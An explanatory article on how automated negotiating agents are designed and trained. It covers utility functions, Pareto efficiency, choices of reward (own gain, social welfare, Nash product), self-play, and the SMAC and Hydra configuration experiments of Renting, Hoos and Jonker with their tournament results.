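# How AI agents are trained to negotiate, and how they behave when interests partly conflict

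## What a negotiating agent is and what it can be trained to maximise

A negotiating agent is a computer program that makes, accepts and refuses offers on behalf of a person, a firm or another program. Research on these agents, known as automated negotiation, goes back to the 1980s. Proposed uses include scheduling calendars, controlling traffic lights, and balancing supply and demand in local power grids. Since 2010, researchers have entered their agents in a yearly tournament, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC).

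For most of this history people wrote the strategies by hand. Renting (2025) objects in *Learning in automated negotiation*, a Leiden University dissertation, that hand-written strategies inherit their designers' assumptions and tend to do poorly on problems and against opponents they weren't tuned for. A computer can instead find the strategy, either by algorithm configuration (an automatic search for a program's best parameter settings) or by reinforcement learning (improvement by trial and error). Both methods need a number to maximise. It can be the agent's own gain, the joint gain of both sides or some mixture, and the choice affects the trained agent's behaviour a good deal.

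### Outcomes, utilities and the rules of the exchange

Most negotiations cover several issues at once. In Renting's example, someone buying a computing server has to settle the price, the support period, the type and number of processors and the delivery date. An outcome, written ω, fixes one value v_b for every issue b. The number of possible outcomes grows quickly with the number of issues, so ten issues with five values each give 9,765,625 outcomes.

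Each party has a utility function, which turns an outcome into a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is to that party. The usual form is additive:

u(ω) = Σ w(b) · w_b(v_b)

Here w(b) is the weight of issue b, and a party's weights sum to 1. The term w_b(v_b) scores the value chosen on that issue, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The formula is a simplification because it cannot represent cases where the importance of one issue depends on another, such as when a long support period matters only if the processor is unreliable.

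Suppose a buyer and a seller are negotiating two issues, price (low or high) and delivery (fast or slow). The buyer puts 0.7 of the weight on price and 0.3 on delivery, and prefers low and fast. The seller puts 0.4 on price and 0.6 on delivery, and prefers high and slow. A low price with slow delivery gives the buyer 0.7 and the seller 0.6, while a high price with fast delivery gives them 0.3 and 0.4. Both do better with the first deal because each gives way on the issue that matters less to it. A deal is Pareto-efficient if no other deal makes one party better off without making the other worse off, so the high price with fast delivery is not Pareto-efficient. The deals that are Pareto-efficient form the Pareto frontier.

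Such trades would be easy to find if the parties could see each other's weights, but normally they cannot. *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation* (Stern, Kraus and Sarne, 2022) uses the ANAC setting, in which the issues and their possible values are public but each agent knows only its own utility function.

A protocol sets the rules for exchanging offers. Under the alternating-offers protocol, one agent opens by proposing a value for every issue. The other accepts, walks away or makes a counter-offer, to which the first agent then responds. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) still describes this as the standard protocol for two parties. *Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues, 2017) specifies a stacked version for larger groups, with the same three moves, in which the negotiation ends once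 all the agents agree.

A deadline, set in rounds or seconds, ensures that the negotiation ends. Clock time is common because searching millions of outcomes for a suitable offer can itself be slow. If the deadline passes without a deal or someone walks away, each party receives its no-deal outcome, which represents what it could get elsewhere and is worth zero in most experiments. In some scenarios, a deal also loses value the later it is reached. In the model of Stern and colleagues, a deal with utility U agreed in round t of T is worth U · df^(t/T), where df is a discount factor. With df = 0.5, a deal worth 0.7 at the start is worth 0.35 in the last round.

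### Why bargaining is a mixed-motive setting

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) arranges strategic situations by how far the parties' interests coincide. They range from pure common interest, where whatever helps one party helps the others, to pure conflict, where one party's gain always comes with another's loss. Everything in between is mixed-motive, including bargaining, because the parties gain by agreeing but want different agreements. Splitting a fixed sum of money is mixed-motive even though every cent for one side comes from the other, because both get nothing if they fail to agree and so share an interest in reaching some split.

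Mixed motives are the normal case. If two players have two options each and rank the four possible results, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Machine learning nevertheless became known for chess, go and two-player poker, where the players have no common interest. Dafoe and colleagues used keywords to sort multi-agent papers by type of game and found that 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to work on conflicting interests, against 2% in economics. Keyword sorting is crude, but a gap that large would probably remain even if some papers were misclassified. The gap matters here because training methods that work well in chess are not guaranteed to work well in bargaining.

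### The parts of an agent

In *Decoupling Negotiating Agents to Explore the Space of Negotiation Strategies* (2012), Baarslag, Hindriks and colleagues divided a negotiating agent into a bidding strategy, an opponent model and an acceptance strategy. They rebuilt leading agents of the time in this form, then combined parts from different agents and obtained strategies that beat the existing ones. *ChargingBoul* (2025), which describes a recent tournament-style agent, still presents this division as the typical design.

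The bidding strategy picks the agent's next offer. Many bidding strategies base the offer on how much time is left. An agent using a Boulware strategy concedes almost nothing until shortly before the deadline, while one using a conceder strategy makes concessions early. Other strategies match the opponent's concessions, or search deals that are equally good for the agent to find one the opponent will like better.

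That last kind of search needs an opponent model, an estimate of what the other side wants. The simplest models count how often the opponent repeats each term. For example, a seller that names slow delivery in every offer while varying the price probably cares more about delivery. *ChargingBoul* updates a count of this sort with every bid it receives. Stern and colleagues' agent instead estimates how likely the opponent is to accept a given deal and uses that probability as a stand-in for the opponent's utility, since the two tend to rise together.

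*Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls opponent modelling the most important part of the field because, as in poker, an agent gains by finding its opponent's habits and weaknesses. Renting stresses that an opponent model also helps an agent find deals near the Pareto frontier, which usually improves the agent's own result and can improve the other side's too.

The acceptance rule determines when the agent accepts an offer. The agent may require a fixed minimum utility, lower that minimum as time runs out, or accept any offer at least as good as the one it was about to make. Each rule has parameters that someone has to set, and *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (2020) used algorithm configuration to set the parameters of both the bidding strategy and the acceptance rule.

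### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning can replace the separate parts with a single policy, a rule that chooses the agent's next action from what it has observed. The policy is often a neural network. In a negotiation, the agent typically observes its own preferences, the offers so far and the time left. It can propose an outcome, accept an offer or walk away. Training adjusts the policy to increase a number called the reward. In bargaining, the reward usually comes only at the end and equals the utility of the agreed deal, or zero if there is no deal.

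Training consists of a great many practice negotiations. At first the policy acts more or less at random. After each batch the learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions which led to high rewards become more likely and actions which led to low rewards become less so. Formally, it seeks the policy with the highest expected value of

Σ γ^t · R(s_t, a_t), summed over the steps t before the deadline,

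where s_t is the situation at step t, a_t the action, R the reward and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. The formula leaves R open. Putting the agent's own utility there is a decision by the designer.

The formula also leaves out the other party. A common shortcut is to treat the other agents as part of the environment, which Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) call reactive training in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*. This is reasonable when the practice opponents are fixed programs, because they do not change in response to what the policy learns. However, the policy fits itself to those particular opponents, and Renting concedes that agents trained against a limited set of them may behave unpredictably in real negotiations.

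Self-play trains an agent against copies of itself, which removes the need for a stock of opponents. It worked very well in go, a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In such games, equilibrium strategies (those from which neither player gains by deviating) are interchangeable, so a player that has learned one equilibrium loses nothing when it meets a player that has learned another. This is not guaranteed in mixed-motive games. One pair of copies may settle on splits that favour whoever moves first, and a separately trained pair on splits that favour whoever moves second. If the first mover from one pair then meets the second mover from the other, each may hold out for the larger share until the deadline passes. Self-play scores alone cannot reveal this fault, but it can show up in cross-play, which tests an agent with partners it did not train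 with.

### Four goals and one example

What should the reward be? Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the perspective of an individual, who wants to do well in a situation with others, from that of a planner, who wants the whole group to do well. An individual's natural goal is its own utility. A planner has several to choose from:

- the sum of the parties' utilities, or social welfare;
- the product of their gains over no deal, whose maximum is the Nash bargaining solution;
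- the utility of the worse-off party, a rule that negotiation researchers associate with the philosopher John Rawls.

Suppose that parties A and B have four possible deals and that no deal is worth zero to both.

| Deal | Utility to A | Utility to B | Sum | Product | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| Q | 0.90 | 0.55 | 1.45 | 0.495 | 0.55 |
| R | 0.70 | 0.74 | 1.44 | 0.518 | 0.70 |
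| S | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.42 | 0.504 | 0.71 |

All four deals are Pareto-efficient, so choosing among them requires another criterion. P maximises A's own utility, Q the sum of utilities, R the Nash product and S the worse-off party's utility. Maximising the sum can leave a wide gap between the parties, as long as the total is high. A very low value for either party pulls the Nash product down sharply, because the values are multiplied. The last criterion depends only on what the worse-off party gets.

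The rules also differ in how much they depend on the scale of each party's utilities. A utility of 1 means only "the best deal for this party", so B's best deal may not benefit B as much as A's best deal benefits A. Doubling all of B's utilities switches the sum's choice from Q to R and the worse-off rule's choice from S to Q. The Nash product still picks R, because every product doubles. These differences don't settle which rule is fair, and two agents whose designers chose different rules can disagree about that.

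### Mixing one's own gain with the other's

A designer need not choose between pure selfishness and a planner's rule. A common compromise gives the agent the reward

(1 − λ) · own utility + λ · other party's utility,

with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the agent is selfish, at 0.5 it counts both parties equally, and at 1 it is selfless. For party A the four deals are then worth:

- P: 1.00 − 0.90λ
- Q: 0.90 − 0.35λ
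- R: 0.70 + 0.04λ
- S: 0.71

P is best until λ ≈ 0.18, where 1.00 − 0.90λ = 0.90 − 0.35λ. Q is then best until λ ≈ 0.51, where 0.90 − 0.35λ = 0.70 + 0.04λ, and R is best above that. So a fairly mild concern for B is enough to move A from P to Q, where A gives up 0.10 and B gains 0.45.

The move from Q to R, by contrast, lowers the total, because A gives up 0.20 and B gains only 0.19. Peysakhovich and Lerer, who use the same mixture, point out that with a weight of at most 0.5, an agent sacrifices its own payoff only if the sum rises. Above 0.5, it may make choices that lower both its own payoff and the total. They therefore tested only the weights 0 and 0.5.

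Stern and colleagues write the mixture differently, with a weight of β on the average utility of all parties and 1 − β on the agent's own. For two parties, λ is half of β, so their fully social agent (β = 1) has λ = 0.5 and still prefers Q to R. Their motivating example is a charity that hires people to lift them out of poverty. The applicants bargain for themselves, while the charity wants the arrangement that does the most good overall. ANAC scored agents on individual utility alone until 2014, and since then it has scored social welfare as well.

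*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) uses reward mixing to measure social dilemmas, situations in which each agent's private incentive works against the group. Its method first trains agents on their own rewards, then has them exchange a growing share of those rewards until they cooperate. The largest share they can keep while still cooperating is the "self-interest level". A high level means that agents need to exchange only a small share of their rewards to cooperate.

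No value of λ selects S. It is worth 0.71 to A whatever λ is, and the better of Q and R is always worth at least about 0.72. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that weighted sums can select only solutions on the convex hull, which is roughly the outline of a rubber band stretched around all the points on a chart of the two utilities. S is Pareto-efficient but lies slightly inside the band, below the straight line from Q to R. *The Operable Pareto Front* (2026), on scheduling computing tasks for drones, proves that no choice of weights can select such points, and notes that all-or-nothing choices help to create them. Negotiations involve many choices of this kind, such as the type of processor.

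The limit also appears in practice, though less clearly. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested eleven weight settings on a small benchmark problem with an inward-curving frontier. Weighted sums missed solutions, while an algorithm that tracks many efficient solutions at once found most of them. The Chebyshev function, a non-linear alternative to the weighted sum, also lost solutions during learning, so the frontier's shape may not have been the only cause.

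*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that weighted sums can find every efficient policy if policies may randomise. For example, an agreement to draw lots, with a 10% chance of Q and a 90% chance of R, gives A 0.720 and B 0.721 on average. Both averages are higher than under S, so S is no longer efficient. But people usually get a single result, not the average, and one time in ten B would end up with 0.55.

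### What training aims at and what negotiation produces

The table shows which deal each goal favours, but A can only get a deal that B accepts. Suppose A cares only about itself, has one offer left and is sure that B would accept Q. Demanding P gives A a higher expected utility only if the probability that B accepts it is above 0.90. If A thinks B might well refuse such a lopsided deal, the selfish choice is Q, which also has the highest sum. A selfish agent can therefore create joint gains even if its reward gives them no weight. In ANAC 2015, the agent Atlas3 won both the individual-utility and the social-welfare category.

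But consent is a weak safeguard. In the last round B gets 0.10 from accepting P and nothing from refusing, so a B that considers only this deal should accept. An agent may therefore hold out in the hope that the other side will give in, but holding out can fail. Renting reports that in a tournament among 2022 ANAC entries, the best-performing agent reached no deal in about 11% of its negotiations. A designer who sees that agent's high average score could easily overlook the surplus (the total gain from agreeing) that both sides lost in those negotiations.

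An agent trained to maximise the sum of utilities can be exploited, because it relies on what it can learn about the other party's private preferences. Suppose A maximises the sum and B lets A believe that Q is worth 0.50 to B, when it is really worth 0.55. The apparent sum for Q drops to 1.40, so A switches to R. B then gets 0.74 instead of 0.55, while A loses 0.20 and the true total falls slightly. Stern and colleagues raise this problem for groups that mix selfish and social agents, where nobody can tell whether disclosed preferences are real or meant to deceive.

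Concern for others can also benefit the agent that has it. Peysakhovich and Lerer studied the Stag Hunt, in which two players each hunt a stag or gather mushrooms. Hunting together gives each a payoff of 2, gathering always gives 1, and hunting alone gives a low payoff, say −2. A selfish player should hunt only if it believes its partner will hunt with a probability of at least 0.75. For a prosocial player, which weighs both payoffs equally, the threshold falls to 0.375 because it also counts its partner's loss from hunting alone. The prosocial player is therefore more willing to hunt, its partner learns to expect this, and both more often end up with 2. In their experiments with two players, making one prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. This result depends on both hunters agreeing that the stag is the best outcome. In bargaining, A and B rank P, Q and R in opposite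 orders, so an agent that leans towards its partner's favourite deal may end up with less.

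## Tuning a negotiation strategy automatically, and building a set of strategies

Most agents in the ANAC tournaments pursue the simplest of these goals, their own utility. Competitors usually turn that goal into a working strategy by hand. They write a strategy with some adjustable numbers, run it against a few older agents, change a number and run it again. This is slow, so they tend to test with a small sample of opponents and scenarios.

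Algorithm configuration automates this work. Given a program with adjustable parameters, a set of problems and a measure of performance, it searches for the parameter values that make the program perform best on those problems. A complete set of values is called a configuration. The technique had already improved solvers for logic problems and for optimisation problems with whole-number variables before anyone applied it to large sets of negotiations.

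Unlike those problems, a negotiation includes another agent that can respond to the solver. In the Delft master's thesis *Strategy Configuration and Selection for Automated Negotiation Agents*, Renting (2019) handled this by treating each pairing of an opponent with a scenario as one problem instance. This is the same shortcut as reactive training in reinforcement learning, and it gives no more assurance about opponents that adapt than reactive training does.

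People had tried to automate the tuning before, mostly with genetic algorithms. These keep a population of candidates, combine and randomly alter the better ones, and repeat this over many generations. Renting lists three such attempts. Dworman and colleagues evolved an if-then rule for a three-player coalition game in 1996, Matos and colleagues a mix of basic tactics in 1998, and Eymann a strategy with six parameters in 2001. All three tested each strategy only against copies of itself. Matos and Eymann used a single scenario, and Matos also assumed that the agent knew its opponent's preferences perfectly. A strategy evolved under these conditions can do very well against its own copy and still lose to almost any other opponent.

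### The agent and its thirteen parameters

In *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies*, Renting, Holger Hoos and Catholijn Jonker set out to tune an agent on a much larger and more varied set of negotiations. Their Dynamic Agent has the usual three parts. The opponent model is a simple frequency count and has no parameters to tune. The bidding and acceptance strategies together have thirteen.

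To make an offer, the agent gives each outcome ω a score at time t, which runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, and proposes the outcome with the highest score:

f(ω, t) = F(t) · u(ω) + (1 − F(t)) · f_n(ω)

F(t) = δ · (1 − t^(1/e))

Here u is the agent's own utility, f_n stands for what the opponent wants, and F(t) is the weight on the agent's own utility. F starts at δ, a number between 0 and 1, and falls to zero at the deadline, so the agent's offers move towards what the opponent wants as time passes.

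The parameter e controls when that happens. A value above 1 gives a conceder strategy, a value of exactly 1 gives a steady decline, and a value below 1 gives a Boulware strategy. F(t) falls to half of δ at t = 0.5^e, so the weight has halved by half-time when e = 1, but only after 96.6% of the time has passed when e = 0.05.

The last bidding parameter, n, determines which of five versions of f_n the agent uses. With n = 5, f_n is the opponent's estimated utility. The other four compare an outcome with an offer the opponent has made, either its latest or the one that was best for the agent. Two penalise any outcome that gives the opponent more or less than that offer would. The other two penalise only outcomes that give it less, so the agent has no reason to give the opponent more than that offer would.

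With n = 5, the formula looks just like a mixed reward with λ = 1 − F(t). But λ is part of the goal in a mixed reward, while the weight on the opponent in the bidding formula is only a tactic. A tuning procedure will keep that weight only to the extent that it raises whatever the procedure maximises.

Some scenarios have 400,000 outcomes, and scoring every one would take too long, so during the negotiation the agent uses its own genetic algorithm to search for high-scoring outcomes. Six of the thirteen parameters control this search, such as the population size and the rate of random changes.

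The other four govern acceptance. The agent accepts an offer if

α · u(offer) + β ≥ u(its own next offer),

with α between 1 and 1.1 and β at most 0.2. Both allow some slack. If the agent is about to demand an outcome worth 1.00, α = 1.015 and β = 0.017 let it accept an offer worth 0.97. From a certain moment t_acc, somewhere in the last tenth of the session, a second and looser rule joins the first. The agent then also takes any offer that reaches a lower bound γ, which is either the best or the average of the opponent's recent offers.

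### How the search works

The three researchers measured a configuration θ by the average of the utilities o(θ, π) it obtained over a set Π of instances:

O(θ, Π) = (1/|Π|) · Σ o(θ, π)

This formula doesn't include the opponent's utility. They also removed the no-deal values from the scenarios, so a failed negotiation counts as zero. A lost deal therefore lowers a configuration's score only by what the agent itself would have gained.

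The training set pairs 20 opponents with 56 scenarios, giving 1,120 instances. Each negotiation can last 60 seconds, so testing one configuration on the whole set could take more than 18 hours. A faster computer would not shorten this, because the deadline is set in real time. Testing every candidate configuration on every instance is therefore impractical.

They used SMAC (Sequential Model-based Algorithm Configuration), a general-purpose configurator that can work from partial tests. It repeats the following steps until it reaches its time limit.

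1. SMAC keeps a run history, which records for each negotiation the configuration, a description of the instance and the utility obtained.
2. It fits a random forest to the history. This is a large set of decision trees, each fitted to a different sample of the data, whose predictions SMAC averages. The forest can estimate the utility of configurations that have not yet negotiated at all.
3. SMAC uses these estimates to choose a list of promising configurations.
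4. Each of them races against the incumbent, the best configuration so far. The challenger first plays one instance that the incumbent has already played. If its total on the shared instances is lower, SMAC drops it. If not, it plays two more instances, then four, then eight.
5. A challenger that has caught up with all the incumbent's instances without falling behind becomes the new incumbent.

The incumbent also plays one more negotiation before each race, so a configuration continues to be tested for as long as it remains the incumbent. If it has played 15 negotiations, a challenger can catch up in four rounds (1 + 2 + 4 + 8). A challenger that concedes everything at once will probably be rejected after the first or second round. Rejecting configurations this early lets SMAC test many of them, but it may also reject a good one after a single unlucky negotiation. ParamILS, an older configurator,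 also rejects weak candidates early, but it has no predictive model to suggest which configurations to try next.

The researchers ran SMAC 300 times in parallel for four hours each. Four hours allows about 240 full-length negotiations, so no single run could test even one stubborn configuration on all 1,120 instances. Each run produced one winning configuration. To choose among the winners, the researchers refitted the forest and took the configuration with the highest predicted utility. A separate test is even more necessary because they based the final choice on a prediction.

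### Telling the search what it is looking at

The forest can apply what it learns from one instance to another only if it has some description of how they are similar. The researchers therefore described each instance with a set of numbers, called instance features. Six of these describe the scenario: the number of issues, the average number of values per issue, the number of outcomes, how unevenly the agent weights the issues, and the average and spread of its utility over all outcomes.

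Four more describe the opponent: how long it takes to reach agreement, how far it concedes at most, how far on average, and how well a default strategy does against it. Each is given as an average and a measure of how much it varies.

The maximum concession, for example, is 1 minus the lowest utility the opponent has demanded, divided by 1 minus the utility the opponent would get from the agent's favourite deal. A value of 1 means the opponent has given in completely. In the example of A and B, A's favourite deal is P, which gives B 0.10. If the worst deal B proposes for itself is Q, which gives it 0.55, its maximum concession is (1 − 0.55)/(1 − 0.10), or one half.

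To see whether the features helped, the researchers ran the whole search three times with them and three times without. They compared the results with two baselines, a configuration from the older paper on which they had based the agent and their own best hand-tuned configuration. The test set paired each of 16 opponents with each of 28 scenarios, giving 448 instances.

| Configuration | Average utility in training | Average utility in the test |
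|---|---|---|
| From the literature | 0.533 | 0.563 |
| Tuned by hand | 0.769 | 0.763 |
| SMAC without features (three searches) | 0.785, 0.770, 0.792 | 0.779, 0.760, 0.774 |
| SMAC with features (three searches) | 0.800, 0.816, 0.803 | 0.792, 0.795, 0.789 |

All three searches with features beat all three without them. That would happen by chance one time in twenty, so the evidence is good but not overwhelming. One of the searches without features did slightly worse in the test than the hand-tuned agent.

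The table leaves out the time needed to collect the features. The researchers had the hand-tuned agent negotiate ten times on every training instance, which could take up to 187 hours on top of the 1,200 hours of search. They also used the training opponents' true utility functions to calculate the features. The agent never sees those functions, so this gives it no unfair advantage in the test, but someone tuning an agent for use against real companies would not have them.

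Most of the improvement over the literature came from hand-tuning, which raised the test score by 0.200. The best automatic search added another 0.032, which is a lot in a close tournament.

### The tournament

The researchers entered the configuration with the best training score in a tournament against the 16 test opponents. Each pair of agents negotiated ten times in each of the 28 test scenarios, for a total of 38,080 negotiations. The table shows the results for four of the 17 agents.

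| Agent | Own utility | Opponent's utility | Social welfare | Negotiations with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Agent (tuned by SMAC) | 0.795 | 0.566 | 1.361 | 92.2% |
| SimpleAgent | 0.756 | 0.437 | 1.194 | 80.1% |
| RandomDance | 0.737 | 0.716 | 1.453 | 99.8% |
| HardlinerParty | 0.496 | 0.240 | 0.735 | 49.6% |

In *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies*, the tuned agent won its tournament by 5.1% over SimpleAgent. In a control tournament without it, the top two agents were only 0.01% apart. The tuned agent also did better than SimpleAgent on every other measure in the paper, including the opponent's utility, so it was not simply a more ruthless version of SimpleAgent.

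The tuned agent averaged 0.058 more utility than RandomDance, while its opponents averaged 0.150 less than RandomDance's opponents. These averages include failed negotiations, which hides where the difference comes from. For example, HardlinerParty's average utility and share of deals are both 0.496, as expected for an agent that always demands its best outcome and gets either 1 or nothing. Dividing average utility by the share of deals gives the average value of an agreement. For the tuned agent, that is 0.862 for itself and 0.614 for the other side, a total of 1.476. The total for RandomDance is 1.456.

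When the tuned agent does reach a deal, then, it creates slightly more joint value than the agent with the highest social welfare. Its lower social welfare comes from the 7.8% of negotiations in which nobody got anything. (The comparison is rough, because the failures may be concentrated in the scenarios with the least to share.)

Judged by its own earnings, the agent was right to take this risk. RandomDance earned about 0.738 per deal and nearly always reached one. The tuned agent earned 0.862 per deal, which more than made up for failing to reach a deal in about one negotiation in thirteen. A planner would count those failures differently, because each one also deprived the other party of its whole gain.

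### Conceding in the last tenth of a second

The winning configuration has δ = 0.961, e = 0.00105 and n = 5. With so small an e, the exponent 1/e is about 952, and F stays flat for almost the entire session. The table compares it with the two baselines. (*Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* gives the hand-tuned δ as 0.95 in one place and 0.98 in another. The calculation uses 0.98, and the choice makes little difference.)

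| Time left of 60 seconds | F, literature (e = 0.5) | F, tuned by hand (e = 0.05) | F, tuned by SMAC (e = 0.00105) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.375 | 0.980 | 0.961 |
| 4.5 seconds | 0.072 | 0.774 | 0.961 |
| 0.6 seconds | 0.010 | 0.178 | 0.961 |
| 0.06 seconds | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.590 |

At t = 0.99, the agent still puts a weight of 0.961 on its own utility. At t = 0.999, with 0.06 seconds left, the weight is still 0.59. The hand-tuned agent's weight falls to 0.59 with 2.7 seconds left, and the configuration from the literature starts below 0.59.

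Suppose party A uses the winning configuration and has estimated B's utilities correctly. As calculated earlier, A prefers P until the weight on B reaches about 0.18, then Q until about 0.51, then R. A would therefore demand P, which leaves B with 0.10, until 0.12 seconds before the deadline. It would then offer Q, and switch to R 0.045 seconds before the deadline. With e = 0.05 and everything else unchanged, it would switch to Q 5.5 seconds before the deadline and to R 2.1 seconds before it.

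Probably few of these last concessions reach the opponent. The agents take turns, and the tuned agent has only a few hundredths of a second to search for an offer, send it and wait for a reply. If the opponent is computing its own move during that time, the tuned agent has no time left to make an offer. The tuned agent therefore comes close to never conceding in the offers it sends.

Its acceptance rule is much less strict. From t_acc = 0.925, 4.5 seconds before the deadline, the agent accepts any offer at least as good as the average of the opponent's recent ones. The hand-tuned agent waits until t = 0.98, 1.2 seconds before the deadline, and holds out for the best of the recent offers. The search therefore produced an agent that makes firmer proposals but accepts offers more readily. Presumably, many of its deals happen when an opponent improves its offer near the deadline and the agent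 accepts.

All six searches ended with e between 0.00105 and 0.00429, at most one-eleventh of the hand-tuned value, even though the permitted range ran up to 2. Five of the six also ended with the softer acceptance bound, and all six produced strategies that loosened their acceptance before t = 0.95.

The experiment favoured such a strategy in two ways. The researchers had removed the discount factors from the scenarios, so a deal in the last instant was worth as much as one in the first second. Most of the opponents also conceded as the deadline approached, so an agent could gain by waiting. If both sides waited, they would be playing a game of chicken, in which each counts on the other to yield and both lose if neither does.

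### Building a set of strategies

No single strategy is best against every opponent. An agent that always waits will lose deals with opponents that also wait, and one that always concedes early will give too much to opponents that would have conceded anyway. In *Automated Configuration and Usage of Strategy Portfolios for Mixed-Motive Bargaining*, Renting, Hoos and Jonker (2022) therefore tuned several configurations of the same Dynamic Agent, called a portfolio, and added a program that chooses among them.

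Others had tried choosing among strategies before. As Renting recounts, Ilany and Gal built a selector that chose an agent from past ANAC competitions based on the scenario but not the opponent. It improved their results, but they did not win the competition. Kawata and Fujita used trial and error to find which of seven agents from past competitions did best for each opponent and scenario. They repeated exactly the same negotiation 100 times, so what they learned did not carry over to new negotiations.

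A set picked from existing agents may also include some that are worse than another member in every case and only make the choice harder. The whole set may do badly against some opponents. Renting and colleagues used Hydra, a method for building portfolios automatically, so that each new strategy would fill a gap left by the earlier ones.

Hydra first runs SMAC in the ordinary way, which gives the configuration with the best average. It then runs SMAC again on the same training instances with a different measure of performance:

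r_k(θ, s) = max{ r(θ, s), r(AS(Θ, s), s) }

Here r(θ, s) is the utility the candidate θ obtains on instance s, and AS(Θ, s) is the strategy the selector would pick for s from the existing portfolio Θ. A candidate gets credit where it beats the portfolio and isn't penalized where it does worse, because the selector is assumed not to use it there.

Suppose the portfolio obtains 0.90 on one instance and 0.40 on another. Candidate X obtains 0.85 and 0.50, and candidate Y obtains 0.50 and 0.70. Ordinary tuning would prefer X because its average is 0.675, compared with 0.60 for Y. Under Hydra's measure, X scores (0.90 + 0.50)/2 = 0.70 and Y scores (0.90 + 0.70)/2 = 0.80. Y joins the portfolio despite its lower average because it improves the portfolio's weak result on the second instance more than X does.

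Four rounds of Hydra produced these strategies:

| Strategy | e | Time left when F has halved | Average utility in training | Average utility in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ1 | 0.00199 | 0.08 seconds | 0.815 | 0.742 |
| θ2 | 0.06232 | 2.5 seconds | 0.788 | 0.734 |
| θ3 | 0.01093 | 0.45 seconds | 0.789 | 0.754 |
| θ4 | 0.02090 | 0.86 seconds | 0.773 | 0.721 |

θ1 closely resembles the 2020 winner. The most useful addition to it, θ2, concedes about as early as the agent that the researchers had tuned by hand two years before. In the test, θ1 alone was best on 28% of the instances and θ2 on 17%. It seems that the human choice of e was a good answer to some opponents and a poor one on average. The configurations also differ in their other parameters, so timing may not be the whole explanation.

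### Choosing the right strategy

The selector uses the instance features to predict which strategy will do best. Many classification and regression methods could make this prediction, each with its own settings. Renting and colleagues built the selector with AutoFolio, which treats the choice of method as another configuration problem and solves it with SMAC.

The researchers had to change how AutoFolio tests the selector. Normally it splits the training instances into ten parts and tests the selector on each part after fitting it to the other nine. But each opponent appears in 56 training instances and each scenario in 20, so the selector can do well on the held-out part by recognising an opponent from other scenarios, which won't help with a new opponent. The researchers divided the opponents and the scenarios into four groups each, giving 16 combinations. For each test they held out one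 combination (70 instances), discarded the 420 instances that shared an opponent or a scenario with it, and fitted the selector to the remaining 630.

To judge the result, they calculated what a perfect selector would achieve by trying every strategy on every instance and taking the best for each. For the other columns, they gave the real selector the opponents' features in advance.

| Strategies available | Training, perfect choice | Training, AutoFolio | Test, perfect choice | Test, AutoFolio |
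|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ1 | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.742 | 0.742 |
| θ1, θ2 | 0.870 | 0.865 | 0.824 | 0.785 |
| θ1 to θ3 | 0.875 | 0.869 | 0.832 | 0.776 |
| θ1 to θ4 | 0.879 | 0.868 | 0.840 | 0.784 |

With all four strategies, AutoFolio reached 0.784 in the test, where perfect selection would have reached 0.840. AutoFolio gained 0.042 over θ1 alone, out of a possible 0.098, compared with 0.053 out of a possible 0.064 in training. Despite the stricter checks, the selector was much less effective on unfamiliar opponents and scenarios.

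The table also shows almost all the benefit came from adding θ2. The third and fourth strategies slightly raised the best achievable result, but the selector did no better with them in the test. Hydra's measure assumes that the selector will use a new strategy only where it helps, but a real selector makes mistakes.

For the tournament, the researchers left out θ4 because it had not improved results in training. Opponents' features were no longer available in advance, so the agent had to learn them. It used θ1 in its first two encounters with each opponent to observe its behavior, and after that the selector chose the strategy. The opponents, some of which also learn from experience, got a head start of one round of negotiations.

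The agent won with an average utility of 0.788. MetaAgent, which the researchers had included for comparison with Ilany and Gal's way of picking from existing strategies, came second with 0.752. θ1 alone had scored 0.742 in the same kind of tournament. That would probably have put it behind both MetaAgent and MetaAgent's 2013 successor, although a similar agent had won in 2020 against largely different opponents. Because the opponents changed, the two winning scores, 0.795 in 2020 and 0.788 in 2022, don't show that the portfolio made the agent worse.

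Opponents also did better against the portfolio agent, averaging a utility of 0.627, compared with 0.560 against θ1. Social welfare rose from 1.302 to 1.414, and the average distance from the Pareto frontier halved, even though the researchers had optimised only the agent's own utility. The selector probably avoided some failed negotiations by choosing a strategy that concedes earlier when the opponent was stubborn, and reaching a deal benefits both parties. However, optimising only the agent's own utility can improve joint outcomes only up to a point. Renting, Hoos and Jonker (2022) report in *Automated Configuration and Usage of Strategy Portfolios for Bargaining*, another version of the same paper, that the portfolio agent reached a deal in 92.3% of its negotiations. Mamenchis, the agent with the highest social welfare (1.498), reached a deal in 99.3%, but its own utility averaged only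 0.636.

Puzzlingly, the three strategies scored 0.788 in the tournament, where the selector first had to learn about its opponents, but only 0.776 on the same test instances when it had the opponents' features from the start. This difference is a third of the winning margin, so small gaps in these tables deserve some caution.

### Fitting the training set too closely

θ1 was clearly ahead in training, with 0.815 against 0.789 for θ3. In the test the order reversed, and θ3 led by 0.754 to 0.742. All four strategies scored lower in the test, which suggests that the test instances were harder, but θ1 fell by 0.073 and θ3 by only 0.035.

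This looks like overfitting, in which the search tuned θ1 partly to peculiarities of the 20 training opponents. Hydra's method makes that likely, because SMAC selected θ1 for its average over the whole training set, and any coincidence that raised this average counted in θ1's favour. SMAC selected θ3 for a different quality, so θ3's own average was less likely to be inflated. The 2020 results show a milder version, with a fall of 0.021 for the SMAC-tuned winner and 0.006 for the hand-tuned agent.

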